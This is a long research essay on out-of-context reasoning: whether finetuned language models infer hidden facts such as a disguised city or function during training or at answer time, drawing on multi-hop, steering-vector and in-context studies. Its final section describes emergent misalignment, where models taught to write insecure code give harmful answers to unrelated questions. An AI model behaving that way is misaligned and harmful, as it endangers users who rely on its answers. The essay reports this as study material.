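On four-hop questions, every model scored at or near chance. The Gemini results are less certain because users can't turn off that model's written reasoning. Greenblatt counted any answer that came back with reasoning as wrong, and he estimates a slightly under 10% chance that hidden reasoning substantially inflated the scores.

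Greenblatt also tested sums of recalled numbers, which are closer to the city problem because the model can recall the numbers in parallel. Gemini 3 Pro correctly added two such numbers 89% of the time. With six numbers, where the median total was 288, its answer was within 10 of the correct total 75% of the time. Such rough accuracy could be enough for noisy distances and a small set of famous cities. But when the model had to name the element whose atomic number was the sum of two recalled numbers, it was right only 36% of the time. Locating City 50337 also ends with the model turning a combined result into a name.

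These results make answer-time inference more plausible for recent models than for the ones in *Connecting the Dots*. Greenblatt found that GPT-4 answered only 9.7% of two-hop questions and 3.9% of three-hop questions correctly. Yet GPT-4 was better at identifying hidden cities than GPT-3.5, which was right 56% of the time. A model that could rarely combine two well-known facts probably couldn't regularly combine several distances it had only just learned. The comparison is imperfect, because two-hop questions require one lookup after another and finetuning may have made the distances unusually easy to recall.

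### Inferring a chatbot's name from stored descriptions

*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) tests a different kind of inference from stored facts, called abduction, which means inferring the most plausible explanation for an observation. The researchers finetuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on hundreds of questions and answers describing three invented chatbots. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross gives the wrong answer to yes-or-no questions, and Axolotl uses words that begin with vowels. The training data contained no sample replies from them.

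The researchers then prompted the models with a conversation in which the assistant behaved like one of the chatbots, followed by a question such as "What is your name and how do you behave?" GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time after one or more German replies, compared with 49% without any sample replies. The model must have made at least part of this inference when it answered, because the German replies appeared only in the prompt.

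GPT-4o did not identify the other two chatbots, and it became less likely to call itself Axolotl after seeing replies full of words that begin with vowels. GPT-4o mini did not identify any of the three. The high starting rate for Pangolin suggests that GPT-4o already tended to give that name.

The researchers propose two mechanisms. The model might first infer the behaviour from the replies and then look up which chatbot has it. Or finetuning might have given each name and its description similar representations, so that German text activates both. Only the first mechanism would let a model answer a question such as "Are you named after an amphibian species?", because the answer requires a further inference from the name.

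In a second experiment, the researchers put no sample replies in the prompt and instead finetuned GPT-4o in seven rounds on replies with a growing share of words that begin with vowels. A model that had already learned the chatbot descriptions reached an average share of 50% after four rounds, while one without them needed all seven. From the third round on, the model with the descriptions also called itself Axolotl more often than either of the other names, though less and less often in the last rounds. Both the description and the examples were in the weights, but the model could have connected them either during the later finetuning or when asked for its name.

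The Pangolin result shows that a clue in the prompt can lead the model to recall a relevant fact that the prompt doesn't mention. It is weaker evidence that the model infers the identity of City 50337 when asked. The training documents stated Pangolin's behaviour outright, and the model needed to recall only one such fact, but it would have to combine several distances to identify the city as Paris.

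### Facts learned from separate documents

Models do much worse when they have to combine two facts learned in finetuning. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, invented 693 pairs of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in a city called Showing". They finetuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on these facts, with 30 phrasings of each question. For 450 of the pairs, they also included the two-hop question, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", to teach the models to combine facts. They tested the models on the other 243 pairs.

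All four models recalled the individual facts and usually answered correctly when they could write out the intermediate step. When they had to answer immediately, they scored at chance. The researchers could measure the loss for two of the models, and it was almost the same on correct answers as on randomly swapped ones, so those two showed no sign of even partial success.

The models did better when one of the two facts came from their original training. The researchers finetuned Llama 3 8B on facts such as "Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favorite programming language is Scala", then asked who created her favorite language or when it was released. The model recalled the new facts more than 99% of the time and the existing ones about 65% of the time. It answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. Since Nadia Hassan-Virtanen is fictional, no earlier document could have linked her to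 the answer. Balesni and colleagues consider this definitive evidence that language models can combine facts without writing out the steps.

The model also had some success when both invented facts appeared in the same training document. But the researchers suggest that this lets the model link Russ directly to Showing during training, so the result isn't clear evidence that the model combines facts when it answers.

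They also propose that the failures occur because a representation suited to producing a word may not be suited to looking something up. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce "Hay" as an output, but to answer the two-hop question, it has to use Hay as the input to another lookup.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found evidence for a similar mismatch in small eight-layer transformers trained from scratch. The training data contained every single fact, but only some facts also appeared in two-hop questions. The models learned to answer a new two-hop question if its second fact had appeared in other two-hop questions, even if its first fact had not. If the second fact had appeared only on its own, they failed no matter how long they were trained. The lower layers still identified the bridge entity, which links the two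 facts. But from single facts, the upper layers had mainly learned to output an answer that had already been found, which requires no further lookup.

The same limit appears in models trained on ordinary sentences. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2-sized models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. Some people appeared in two-hop statements during pretraining, and others appeared only in single facts. With the best of nine training data mixes, the models correctly answered 76% of new two-hop questions about the first group. For the second group, two-hop accuracy stayed at 1% to 2% with every mix, although with one mix the models recalled 97% of the single facts.

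Using a single stored distance to locate City 50337 would resemble the Scala case, because the model would combine a new fact (11,800 kilometres from Santiago) with older knowledge of geography. The second step is less familiar than naming Scala's creator, though, since ordinary text rarely goes from a distance to a list of matching cities. The model would also have to combine several new facts from separate documents, after practising using them only to predict distances. Still, the failures that Balesni and colleagues found involve using the result of one new fact to look up another, whereas the model could recall City 50337's distances in parallel. Neither their experiments nor Greenblatt's test whether a model can recall several newly learned facts about the same name in parallel and combine them.

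### How many steps fit in one pass

A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, and each lookup uses some of them. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) traced the layer at which the bridge entity and the answer each first appear in a model's activations. For questions that LLaMA 2 13B answered correctly, the bridge entity appeared on average around layer 8 of 40 and the answer around layer 17. In several of the models they studied, the bridge entity tended to appear later when the answer was wrong, leaving fewer layers for the second lookup.

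The researchers then copied activations from a later layer back into an earlier one, so that the model could run some of its layers again. For up to 66% of the questions that a model had got wrong, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer. That figure counts the best choice for each question, so it overstates how much a fixed second pass would help. Still, it indicates that models sometimes have the knowledge but no layers left that can use it. Zhang and colleagues found something similar with their small transformers, which could answer the kinds of two-hop question they had previously failed to answer once they were made to run through the same four layers twice.

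Filler text gives the network more positions to compute at, but each position still passes through the same number of layers. So it could help the network recall many distances in parallel, but not carry out a longer series of steps.

More recent models still struggle with long chains. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron models with written reasoning switched off, using only facts each model could recall individually. The models answered 37% to 64% of two-hop questions from memory, and at most 12% of those with four or more hops. When the prompt contained the facts, under invented names and mixed with 16 decoy chains, the models answered every two-hop question correctly, and Kimi answered 81% of four-hop questions. The gap suggests that much of the difficulty is in retrieving facts from the weights in a form the model can use, which also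 matters for Treutlein and colleagues' argument from prompted examples.

A correct answer doesn't show that the model took separate steps. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether models break multi-hop questions into single hops or encode the combined relation directly. If the weights already hold the combined relation, at least some of the combining happened during training.

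### Every trained model as a sum over its examples

A mathematical result seems to favour the view that the weights hold examples. In 2020, Pedro Domingos argued that any model trained by gradient descent is approximately a kernel machine, which makes predictions by comparing a new input with each training example. He concluded that a network's weights are in effect a superposition of the examples it was trained on.

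The argument follows from adding up the gradient updates. Let f(x) be the score that the model gives to "Paris" when asked question x. An update on training document s changes the weights by −η ∇ℓₛ, where ℓₛ is the loss on that document. If the step is small, the score changes by about

−η ∇f(x) · ∇ℓₛ

The dot product compares two directions in the space of weights: the one that raises the score for "Paris" and the one that raises the loss on document s. If an update that makes "11,800" more probable after "Santiago" also makes "Paris" more probable for the question, then that document contributes positively. Summing over all updates gives

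f_final(x) ≈ f_start(x) − η Σₛ ∇f(x) · ∇ℓₛ

so the final score is the score before finetuning plus one contribution from each document. For a model with a single output, each contribution is the model's error on the document multiplied by a measure of similarity between the document and the question, which is the kernel. The similarity depends on the weights at the time of each update, so it isn't one fixed measure as in an ordinary kernel machine. The approximation also becomes less accurate as the steps get larger.

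Finetuning adds up many small weight changes, each from a particular batch of distances, and this blurs the difference between storing a latent and storing examples. Suppose finetuning built a direct link from City 50337 to Paris, so that the model only has to retrieve it. That link would still be a sum of these small changes, so the answer would combine contributions from the training examples even if the gradient updates did all of the inference.

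But the formula does not show that the model recalls any of those examples. For the one-weight coin predictor, the formula is exact and has a separate term for every flip, yet nobody could recover an individual flip from the trained weight.

A language model has enough weights to keep many training examples separate, so it might be able to recall some of them. We can't tell from the formula whether it does, because the formula applies equally to a model that memorised every distance and to one that learned only the link to Paris. The model can't calculate the formula's terms one by one when it answers, because that would require the training documents and the weights at every update, and it has neither. The view that the model infers the fact when asked is a stronger claim, because it requires separate distances to become active in the forward pass and lead the model to answer "Paris".

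## Third view: finetuning attaches a name to a concept the model already has

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes pointed out in an online comment on *Connecting the Dots* that GPT-4 could give sensible answers about the function x − 176 before any finetuning, so something in the network must already be able to represent that function. In his account, the early layers process a name such as f, somewhat later layers enter an activation state that amounts to "the idea of x − 176", and the remaining layers compute what follows from that idea and put it into words. Finetuning adds only the link from the name to the idea. At the start, f activates every such idea to a tiny, random extent. Each gradient update then strengthens the link to the idea that best predicts the outputs, until f reliably activates the idea of x − 176.

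This would explain how a model can answer reflection questions that finetuning never taught it to answer. According to Byrnes, the model learned during its original training to turn the idea of a function into an expression such as "x − 176", because this helps it predict program code and maths homework.

Byrnes thinks a model can already have the concept of x − 176 without having seen that function, because language models can represent combinations that appear in no document, such as Gandalf as a Martian pirate. This makes the view consistent with the success on rare functions such as x + 883, but also harder to refute, since any function that a model can discuss when a user writes it out counts as an existing concept. A clear counterexample would be a latent that a model states correctly after finetuning but can't work with when the prompt spells it out.

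The interviewer in *Owain Evans on Situational Awareness and Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, recorded a couple of months after the paper appeared, put Byrnes's objection to Evans. Evans replied that the models had learned a wide range of functions, including modular arithmetic and subtracting 176, and had some success with an unnamed mixture of two rules. But he accepted much of the explanation. The model may come to represent f as it would represent 3x + 1 if a user had written that in the prompt, and he mentioned "very preliminary evidence" for this from follow-up experiments on a simpler task. He also said he had informally asked alignment researchers beforehand whether models could do this kind of reasoning. For most of the results they had said no, so even if the explanation is right, few of them seem to have used it to predict the results.

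### How gradient updates could select a concept

A small calculation shows what "strengthening the link" could involve. Suppose the network has a link of strength a_c from the code "City 50337" to every city c that it knows, and turns these strengths into probabilities that add up to 1:

p_c = e^(a_c) / Σ_k e^(a_k)

Let L_c be the probability that the network would give to the distance in a training document if the hidden city were c. This comes from the geography it already knows. Its prediction for the document is then P = Σ_c p_c L_c, and the loss is −log P. Differentiating the loss with respect to a_c gives the gradient update

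a_c,new = a_c + η(r_c − p_c), where r_c = p_c L_c / P

By Bayes' rule, r_c is the probability of city c given the distance, and p_c is its probability before the distance is known. Each update therefore strengthens the links to cities that the distance makes more likely and weakens the others. The one-weight coin predictor followed a rule of the same form, with the observed flip in place of r_c.

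In an example with only two candidates, Paris and London, each starts with a probability of 0.5, and all errors of up to 200 kilometres are equally likely. A document gives the distance from Kinshasa as 6,000 kilometres. Paris, at about 6,050, fits and London, at about 6,380, does not, so r is 1 for Paris and 0 for London. With a learning rate of 0.1, the link to Paris rises by 0.05, the link to London falls by 0.05, and the probability of Paris rises to about 0.525. A document that gives the distance from Santiago as 11,800 kilometres fits both cities equally well, so the links and probabilities stay the same.

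In this calculation, the network already had the concepts of the cities and the geography, and finetuning changed only the links. Yet the updates combined evidence from many documents and picked out the city that explained them.

Byrnes doubts that this should be called "reasoning", unless models also count as reasoning every time they output a token. The dispute is partly about words, since he agrees with the first view that the gradient updates select the concept. Another commenter accepted his account for simple cases but worried that later updates could build further patterns on a newly linked one, until the result was far from anything in the training data. None of the five tasks in *Connecting the Dots* tests this.

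### Replacing finetuning with one vector

Wang and colleagues looked for the link inside Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. They finetuned it on versions of Functions and Locations and on the choices between risky and safe options from the self-description studies. They used LoRA, which adds a low-rank product BA to a weight matrix, so the matrix's output for an input x changes by BAx. At the rank they chose, 64, this change depends on the input and can be any combination of 64 independent directions, whereas a steering vector is the same for every input.

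They applied LoRA only to the network's MLP blocks, the part of each layer that processes each token's activations separately. One version trained LoRA additions in every layer, and the other trained an addition to a single matrix in one layer. The single-matrix version did at least as well, and the best layer for it depended on the latent.

| Latent | Best single layer | Test result with LoRA in every layer | Where they later added a trained vector |
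|---|---|---|---|
| A preference for risky or safe options | 22 | About as good as the best single layers | The last token before the answer |
| The function 3x + 2 | 2 | Negligible | The tokens of the function's name |
| Tokyo | 15 | Negligible | The tokens of the city's code |

Any single layer from about 20 to 30 worked well for the risk preference. The function could be learned through most of the early and early-middle layers. Only layers 14 to 16 gave useful results for the city, with modest accuracy.

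To see what the single-layer additions did to the activations, Wang and colleagues then ran each finetuned model on a training example and on an unrelated passage about Admiral Nelson's pursuit of the French and Spanish fleet. They recorded the vector BAx for the last 20 tokens of each text and compared the 40 vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposites. The similarity was close to 1 or −1 for almost all of the 780 pairs, so LoRA had learned to push the activations along a single line, although it could have used 64 directions.

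The length and sign of the added vector could still vary from token to token, so it was not quite a steering vector. To test how much this mattered, the researchers extracted one fixed vector from each addition, either by averaging the 20 directions or by taking the direction that accounted for most of their variation, and added it to the original model. For 3x + 2, the fixed vectors reproduced part of what LoRA learned. They came close to LoRA in early layers, but their results varied more and they generalised less well.

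The researchers also trained vectors from scratch. They added a random vector of length 1 to the output of one MLP block, then adjusted only that vector by gradient descent on the finetuning data. On the risk, function and city tasks, these vectors matched or outperformed LoRA on the test questions. A vector trained only to help Gemma predict distances from a code could also lead it to name the city.

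These results led Wang and colleagues to propose that finetuning steers the activations towards an existing concept. Some of the vectors seem to have a readable meaning. When the vector from the safety-trained model was passed directly through the network's output layer, the words it most favoured included "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several other languages, but also "clarinet". For the Tokyo vector, the same method gave fragments with no apparent connection to Tokyo, such as "teger" and "URI".

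### How much a vector could store

These results are evidence against answer-time inference on the tasks where trained vectors succeed. After such training, the only new information in the model is a vector applied to the tokens of the code. If Gemma identified Tokyo by recalling distances, the vector would have to store those distances, and the original weights would have to extract them. Gemma's original training gave it no reason to learn to read a list of distances out of a single vector, although a vector of a few thousand numbers could in principle hold a few hundred. The same training taught Gemma to get from a representation of Tokyo to facts about Tokyo, including its distance from other cities.

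The forward pass might still do some inference. The vector could encode something less specific than Tokyo, such as rough coordinates, and the later layers could map those to the famous city there. In that case, the gradient updates combined the distances and the forward pass converted the result into a name, which is much less inference than the forward pass does under the second view.

The experiment also shows only that one vector is enough. Nothing else was trained, so the solution had to be a vector. Ordinary finetuning can change many more weights and could find a different solution. The single-layer LoRA results are better evidence of what ordinary finetuning does, since LoRA had 64 directions available and used one, but most of the model's weights were fixed there too.

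### Results that do not fit neatly

LoRA in every layer failed the test questions for both the function and the city. If attaching a name to an existing concept were always the easiest way to fit the data, gradient descent should have found that solution even with more weights to change. Wang and colleagues suggest that single-layer LoRA did better because it was less prone to overfitting. LoRA in every layer may have fit the training examples in some other way, perhaps by memorising them.

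This failure may also count against the second view. If the model with LoRA in every layer had memorised the distances, it had the information it needed for inference at answer time, yet it could not name the city. The researchers did not check what the model had stored, so we don't know whether it had memorised them. It is also unclear how the result applies to GPT-3.5, which did identify cities after finetuning through OpenAI's service, because OpenAI has not disclosed how that service changes the weights.

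Wang and colleagues also simplified the original task by finetuning on one disguised city or function at a time, while the models in *Connecting the Dots* learned five cities or 19 functions together. A model with only one hidden city can push every token towards Tokyo, even in a passage about Nelson. With five codes, the push has to depend on which code the model is reading. The vectors trained from scratch avoid part of this problem because the researchers added them only to the tokens of the name, but each vector still served a single name.

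The direction of the vectors poses a more direct difficulty for this view. If finetuning makes "City 12345" stand for London, the obvious vector to add is the model's average activation for "London" minus its activation for the code. Adding this vector works well in early layers. But for the functions that Wang and colleagues compared, the trained vectors had very low similarity to vectors computed this way. Five training runs on the same function, differing only in random seed, also gave vectors with low similarity to one another.

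That seems to conflict with the idea of a single existing concept that training finds. It might not, because the later layers may respond to only a small part of a vector. Suppose every successful vector contains the same useful part, of length 1, and a random part of length 3 that the later layers ignore. If the random parts are at right angles to the useful part and to one another, the similarity between two such vectors is

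1 / (1² + 3²) = 0.1

so two nearly perpendicular vectors could activate exactly the same concept. The training method makes leftover random parts likely. Each vector started at a random point, and the researchers used no weight decay, a common technique that shrinks weights during training, so nothing would remove a part that did not affect the loss. On the other hand, the vectors might have reached the right answers through different circuits, in which case "the concept" is several things. Low similarity alone can't decide between these explanations. Comparing how the vectors change activations in later layers would be more informative, because vectors that activate the same concept should have similar effects there.

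*Connecting the Dots* describes a related mechanism, in which the model learns an embedding (the vector that represents a token when it enters the network) for each name, and this embedding encodes the latent. The paper says the truth cannot be quite that simple, because its models recognised a name with or without a space before it, which can change the tokens, and could also pick the right name when given its value. An embedding affects the network only when its token is in the input, so a changed embedding for one version of a name would not by itself carry over to another. The paper still says it is likely that the models learned some internal representation of each name that encodes its value.

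The unnamed mixture task, where models did poorly but beat the baseline, has no name for a concept to attach to. Byrnes suggested that the prompt's format could serve instead of a name, or that finetuning might make any input activate the concept. The risk preference case somewhat supports this, because a vector on the last token before the answer was enough, without a name. But the mixture task requires the model to represent a pair of rules, and nobody has shown that a single vector can do that.

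### Predicting a function and stating it

If activating one concept lets a model both compute a function and describe it, models that compute a function well should also describe it well. A reader commenting on the researchers' online summary of the paper asked whether the two abilities were connected. One of the researchers compared two measures for every combination of finetuned model and function: accuracy on inputs outside the training range, and the score for writing a definition of the function. The correlation was only about 0.16, so in a linear fit, one measure would account for less than 3% of the variation in the other.

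The researcher also examined one model's answers for the function 1.75x. Its predictions were good between −100 and 100, the range of the training data, and 82% accurate outside it, with errors mainly below −100. But the definitions the researcher listed from the model, which included 1.5x, 2x, 2.8x, 3.5x and 15.72x, were all wrong. The model's predictions matched the true function far better than they matched its own definitions.

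This counts against the simplest version of the third view, in which the name activates "1.75x" and the model's other answers follow from that. The model seems to have had enough information to multiply by about 1.75 but not to state the number. The earlier case of x + 5, which models often described as adding 1, 2 or 3, looks similar. Perhaps finetuning moves the activations into a region that stands for "multiply by a small number", where arithmetic circuits can use the exact position but language circuits cannot.

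The correlation is weak evidence by itself, because it comes from a quick check and the scores for single functions are noisy. It would also be low if most models predicted nearly perfectly outside the training range, because their scores would barely vary. But the same researchers report a broader pattern that points the same way. Their models predicted new examples of the kind they were trained on much more reliably than they stated the latent, so learning to predict does not automatically connect a name to a concept that the model can put into words.

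### Training only the embeddings

In *Understanding the Logical Capabilities of Large Language Models via Out-of-Context Representation Learning*, Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues (2025) added new names to the vocabularies of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B as tokens with random embeddings, and trained only those embeddings. The names stood for the elements of a relation such as "smaller than". To teach an order, the researchers trained the model to answer yes when asked whether v₁ < v₂, whether v₂ < v₃ and so on. They then asked about pairs further apart, such as v₁ and v₄, which no training example had compared.

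With only this minimal information, the results were inconclusive. Both models averaged 45% across the relations and properties tested, compared with 39% for answering yes and no in the same proportions as the training data and 50% for random guessing. The training examples for an order contained only true statements of the form vᵢ < vᵢ₊₁, so training did little to teach the models more than which answer was common. When the researchers added contrasting examples, such as that v₂ is not smaller than v₁, the average rose to 65% for Llama and 60% for Mistral, against a baseline of 49%.

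Shaki and colleagues found that accuracy increased with the distance between the two elements, as it does when people compare numbers. If a model worked out v₁ < v₄ by recalling v₁ < v₂, v₂ < v₃ and v₃ < v₄ and chaining them together, accuracy should instead fall with distance, because longer chains should be harder.

We would expect this if training had placed the tokens along a scale. Suppose each token has a position sᵢ, and the model answers yes to "Is vᵢ smaller than vⱼ?" with probability sigmoid(sⱼ − sᵢ). Training on neighbours pushes each token a little above the one before. If neighbours are 0.5 apart, the model correctly answers yes about 62% of the time for neighbours and about 88% of the time for tokens four places apart, because the gaps add up. If the model instead chained four recalled facts, each correct 90% of the time, all four would be correct only about 66% of the time.

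The embeddings support this explanation. They encoded the order similarly to how the models represent numbers, and in the equality task, tokens described as equal in the training data ended up closer together. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models*, the published version of the study, concludes that "the core reasoning happens during the training, not inference".

The experiment is consistent with both the first view and the third. The ability to compare positions on a scale must have come from the original model, since its weights never changed. But the original model had no order for these tokens, so the gradient updates had to produce one from separate comparisons. Finetuning both attached the names to an existing concept and put them in order within it. As with the steering vectors, however, the researchers had left the model nowhere else to store what it learned. The published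 version also notes that the models still did not reason consistently on every question.

### When the right concept is hard to reach

If finetuning can only link names to what a model already represents, the model should fail in predictable ways when the right concept is missing or weak. This may be why the model answered Istanbul when the hidden city was Ankara. If the Ankara data resembled those for the five main cities, they gave distances to about 500 known places. Even if every distance were off by the full 200 kilometres, a statistical fit would typically locate the city to within 20 kilometres, as long as the errors were independent and the known places lay in all directions. The documents therefore contained more than enough information to rule out Istanbul, which is about 350 kilometres from Ankara.

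The calculation with links suggests how the model could still get this wrong. Suppose its knowledge of geography is too imprecise to separate the two cities, so that each document is equally probable for both and L is the same. The change in each link is then

η(r_c − p_c) = η p_c (L/P − 1)

Whenever a document fits Turkey better than the model's current guesses, L is larger than P and both links grow. Each grows in proportion to p_c, so if the more famous city starts with the stronger link, it gains more from every document and its lead keeps growing. GPT-3.5's average error of 283 kilometres on unseen distances suggests that its knowledge of geography may have been about this imprecise.

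The model could also have learned Ankara's location correctly and then named the most famous city in the area, or, on the second view, recalled a few vague distances and guessed. In all of these explanations, the outcome depends on what the model knew before finetuning. They differ on whether that knowledge limited what the model learned during finetuning or how it later used that information in the forward pass.

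Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, measured this dependence across 70 relations and eleven open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They took a relation that a model had already learned, such as which continent a place is in, and gave each answer a random new label, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia. They then finetuned the model on sentences about an invented novel in which the emblem of Italy shows the crab. The sentences didn't mention continents. Finally, they tested whether the model also assigned the crab to European places missing from the finetuning data, such as Munich.

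Every model learned the labels in its finetuning data perfectly, but how well it extended them to new places varied greatly between relations. The best predictor of this was how easily the original answers could be read from the model's activations before finetuning. To measure this, the researchers reduced each place's activations to 16 numbers and trained a linear probe, which scores each possible answer, such as a continent, by a weighted sum of those numbers. Within each model, the correlation between the probe's accuracy and generalisation was 0.87 to 0.92. It was still 0.70 to 0.82 after they controlled for the number of answers, the number of training examples, how often the places appear in pretraining text, and how well the model could recall the original facts.

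A model can therefore identify Munich as European but be unable to use that fact when generalizing from finetuning. One plausible reason is that if all European places share a direction in the activations, an update that links Paris to "crab" through that direction also affects Munich. If the model stores each place's continent separately, the update affects only Paris. The finetuned models' mistakes support this explanation. When a model gave a place the wrong animal, Mehri and Schütze translated the animal back into a continent. That continent was more often among the probe's top answers for the place than among the original model's top answers. This suggests that the new labels followed the linear structure even where it was wrong.

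Unlike the steering-vector and embedding studies, this one trained all of the model's weights, so restricted updates can't explain the dependence on existing structure. But each document stated a label outright, and no test question asked the models what the animals stood for. The study therefore shows what a model needs to extend a hidden rule to new cases, which is a weaker ability than stating the rule. The researchers also compared relations as they found them and did not test whether making a relation more linear improved generalisation.

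Their work differs in this respect from that of Feng and colleagues (2025), which they discuss as a case of entailment. If a model learns that John lives in Tokyo, and already knows that Tokyo is in Japan and that people in Japan speak Japanese, it follows that people where John lives speak Japanese. In the relabelling task, nothing about Munich strictly follows, so the model has to extend a pattern. In both cases, a newly learned fact is useful only if the model can already connect it to related knowledge.

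The difference between recalling facts and building on them might also explain why the ability to name hidden cities and functions appeared and disappeared from one of Wen and colleagues' copies of OLMo3 to the next. A copy could keep answering factual questions correctly while the linear structure behind those facts weakened and recovered.

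## Does the model find the fact when the training examples are in its prompt?

If a finetuned model identifies City 50337 by recalling distances and working out which city fits them, it should do better when the distances are in its prompt. Treutlein and colleagues therefore also tested GPT-3.5 without finetuning on their five tasks, with 10, 100 or 200 training documents in its prompt. They asked it the same questions as the finetuned models, and it had to answer immediately, without writing out any reasoning. Its average score across each task's questions was lower than the finetuned models' on all five tasks.

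The researchers filtered the examples for relevance, except in Mixture of Functions and Parity Learning, where they drew documents at random. A prompt about one disguised city normally contained only documents that compared that city with the most populous known cities. A prompt about functions contained only input-output pairs for the functions in the question. In Locations and Parity Learning, each document was two chat messages, one for the question and one for the answer, so a 200-shot prompt had 401 messages. GPT-3.5's context window limited prompts to 200 examples.

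The finetuned models had trained on about 5,000 relevant documents for a question about a city or function, and on 32,000 for a question about a parity variable, whereas the prompt contained only 200. A model given the prompt could therefore fail because 200 documents contain too little information to identify the latent, or because it can't use the information they contain.

### Results on the five tasks

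| Task | GPT-3.5 with examples in its prompt | Effect of more examples |
|---|---|---|
| Locations | No better than the baselines | Only the best of the three prompt sizes reported |
| Coins | Essentially failed | Little or none |
| Parity Learning | Below the baseline on almost all questions | Only the best of the three prompt sizes reported |
| Functions | Above the baseline on every kind of question | Slightly better output predictions from 10 to 100, other scores flat |
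| Mixture of Functions | Above the baseline on most questions | Worse scores |

In Locations, the baseline for multiple-choice questions was the same model with no examples, so putting up to 200 distances and directions in the prompt made GPT-3.5 no better at picking Paris from a list. The researchers also tried GPT-4o, a newer model, but only on the free-form questions and on predicting distances, because of the cost. It did better than GPT-3.5 but worse than a finetuned model.

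The prompted model did beat the finetuned ones at function composition, where it had to apply one unnamed function to the result of another, even though the finetuned models had practised such combinations with eight other functions and the prompts contained only single input-output pairs. This may be because a finetuned model must use the result of one newly learned fact to look up another, which the models that Balesni and colleagues tested could not do. A prompted model can consult the examples of both functions at every layer.

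For Mixture of Functions, Treutlein and colleagues used data from ten finetuning runs, one for each pair of rules. A lack of evidence in the longer prompts probably doesn't explain the decline with more examples. Each document came from one of the two rules with equal probability, so the chance of ten documents all coming from the same rule is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.2%. Ten documents therefore almost always show both rules, and another 190 give the model much more text to process but no new rule.

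The researchers had to adjust the parity scores before comparing the two methods. Finetuning on answers that were always 0 or 1 had made the models prone to invalid replies, such as a number where the question called for "True" or "False". The prompted model usually got the format right but could not identify the variables' values, so it often scored 50%. A finetuned model that had learned something could score below 50% because it assigned some probability to invalid answers.

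The researchers therefore rescaled the probabilities of the valid answers so that they added up to 1. Suppose a finetuned model gives the correct answer a probability of 45%, the other valid answer 15%, and invalid replies the remaining 40%. Its raw score is 45%, and its rescaled score is

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75

while a model that follows the format and guesses stays at 50%. The rescaled score is a better measure of what a model has learned about the variables. It overstates how often the finetuned model would give a usable answer.

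Treutlein and colleagues report that the prompted model scored close to 60% overall on parity. But it scored below its own baseline on almost every kind of question, and it could not do the training task even with 200 examples. Reporting the best of three prompt sizes also raises the score slightly. Some of the parity tests used 100 questions, so the score of a model that guessed would have a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. The best of three independent scores with that error would average about 54%, even if the model were only guessing. This selection favours the prompted model, so its failures on Locations and Parity Learning are more convincing.

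For Functions and Mixture of Functions, the researchers finetuned an older version of GPT-3.5 but prompted a newer one, because the older version could not fit 200 examples in its context window. For Locations, they used the same version for both.

### The argument from these failures

The argument by elimination in *Connecting the Dots* has two premises:

1. The model cannot infer the latent from training examples in its prompt.
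2. Inferring the latent from recalled examples is at least as hard as inferring it from examples in the prompt.

If both are true, the finetuned model did not infer the latent when it answered. It could still state the latent, so it must have inferred it during finetuning.

The first premise is false as stated for Functions and Mixture of Functions, where the prompted model beat the baseline. A weaker version of the argument still applies to them. Let p_prompt be how often the model answers correctly with the examples in its prompt, and p_finetuned how often it does so after finetuning. If the second premise holds, answer-time inference can't succeed more often than p_prompt. Training-time inference must then account for at least

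p_finetuned − p_prompt

of the correct answers. If the two rates were 60% and 35%, for example, the gradient updates would have to explain at least 25 percentage points, and either process could explain the remaining 35. For function composition, the difference is negative, so the argument gives no reason to think that training did any of the work.

### Can the model infer the latent from examples in its prompt?

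GPT-3.5 seems to fail most clearly on Parity Learning, where it could not do even the training task. But it may have struggled with parity arithmetic in general rather than with combining documents. A random 200-shot prompt would contain about 12 documents that each reveal one variable's value, because about a third of the documents have five variables, and about 18% of those reduce to a single variable when the others cancel out. The variable in the question would be among those revealed about 78% of the time, yet GPT-3.5 apparently could not use even these documents. Finetuning gave the other models thousands of examples of parity arithmetic.

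GPT-3.5 was also a weak model, and the researchers found in preliminary experiments that GPT-4 did better with prompted examples on every task. This doesn't refute the argument for GPT-3.5, which may be unable to locate a city from memory even if GPT-4 can do so from prompted distances. But the argument is weaker for GPT-4, which was better than GPT-3.5 at stating latents after finetuning. For a current model, someone would have to establish again the first premise, that the model does poorly with prompted examples.

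Treutlein and colleagues chose the tasks and questions to demonstrate out-of-context reasoning and did nothing specific to improve in-context learning, so they consider its poor results less surprising than they might seem. They do not claim that finetuning generally outperforms prompting. Except in Locations, they also wrote the training documents as Python files because this had improved performance in preliminary experiments. They still regard the in-context failures as notable because the failures show that the tasks are hard for the models and that simple pattern matching is unlikely to solve them.

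They also suggest letting the prompted models write out their reasoning. Success would not make answer-time inference more likely, because the finetuned models had to answer without doing so, but it would help explain the original failures. If GPT-3.5 could locate Paris by writing out its steps, then the prompt contained enough information and the model had enough geographic knowledge, so the limit would be what it can do in a single forward pass. If it still failed, it might have misinterpreted the question or had too little knowledge of distances. In that case, the original result would be weak evidence about what a forward pass can do.

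### How much the form of the prompt matters

Studies of emergent misalignment suggest that failure with one prompt format is weak evidence that a model can't infer a latent from examples in its prompt. Emergent misalignment occurs when a model learns a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, and then gives harmful answers to unrelated questions too. Researchers first observed it after finetuning, and Afonin and colleagues later produced it with examples in the prompt, without changing the weights. The latent here is a general tendency, such as recklessness. A single reckless answer displays it, so the model has less to combine than in Locations, but it still has to infer the general tendency from examples that cover only one subject.

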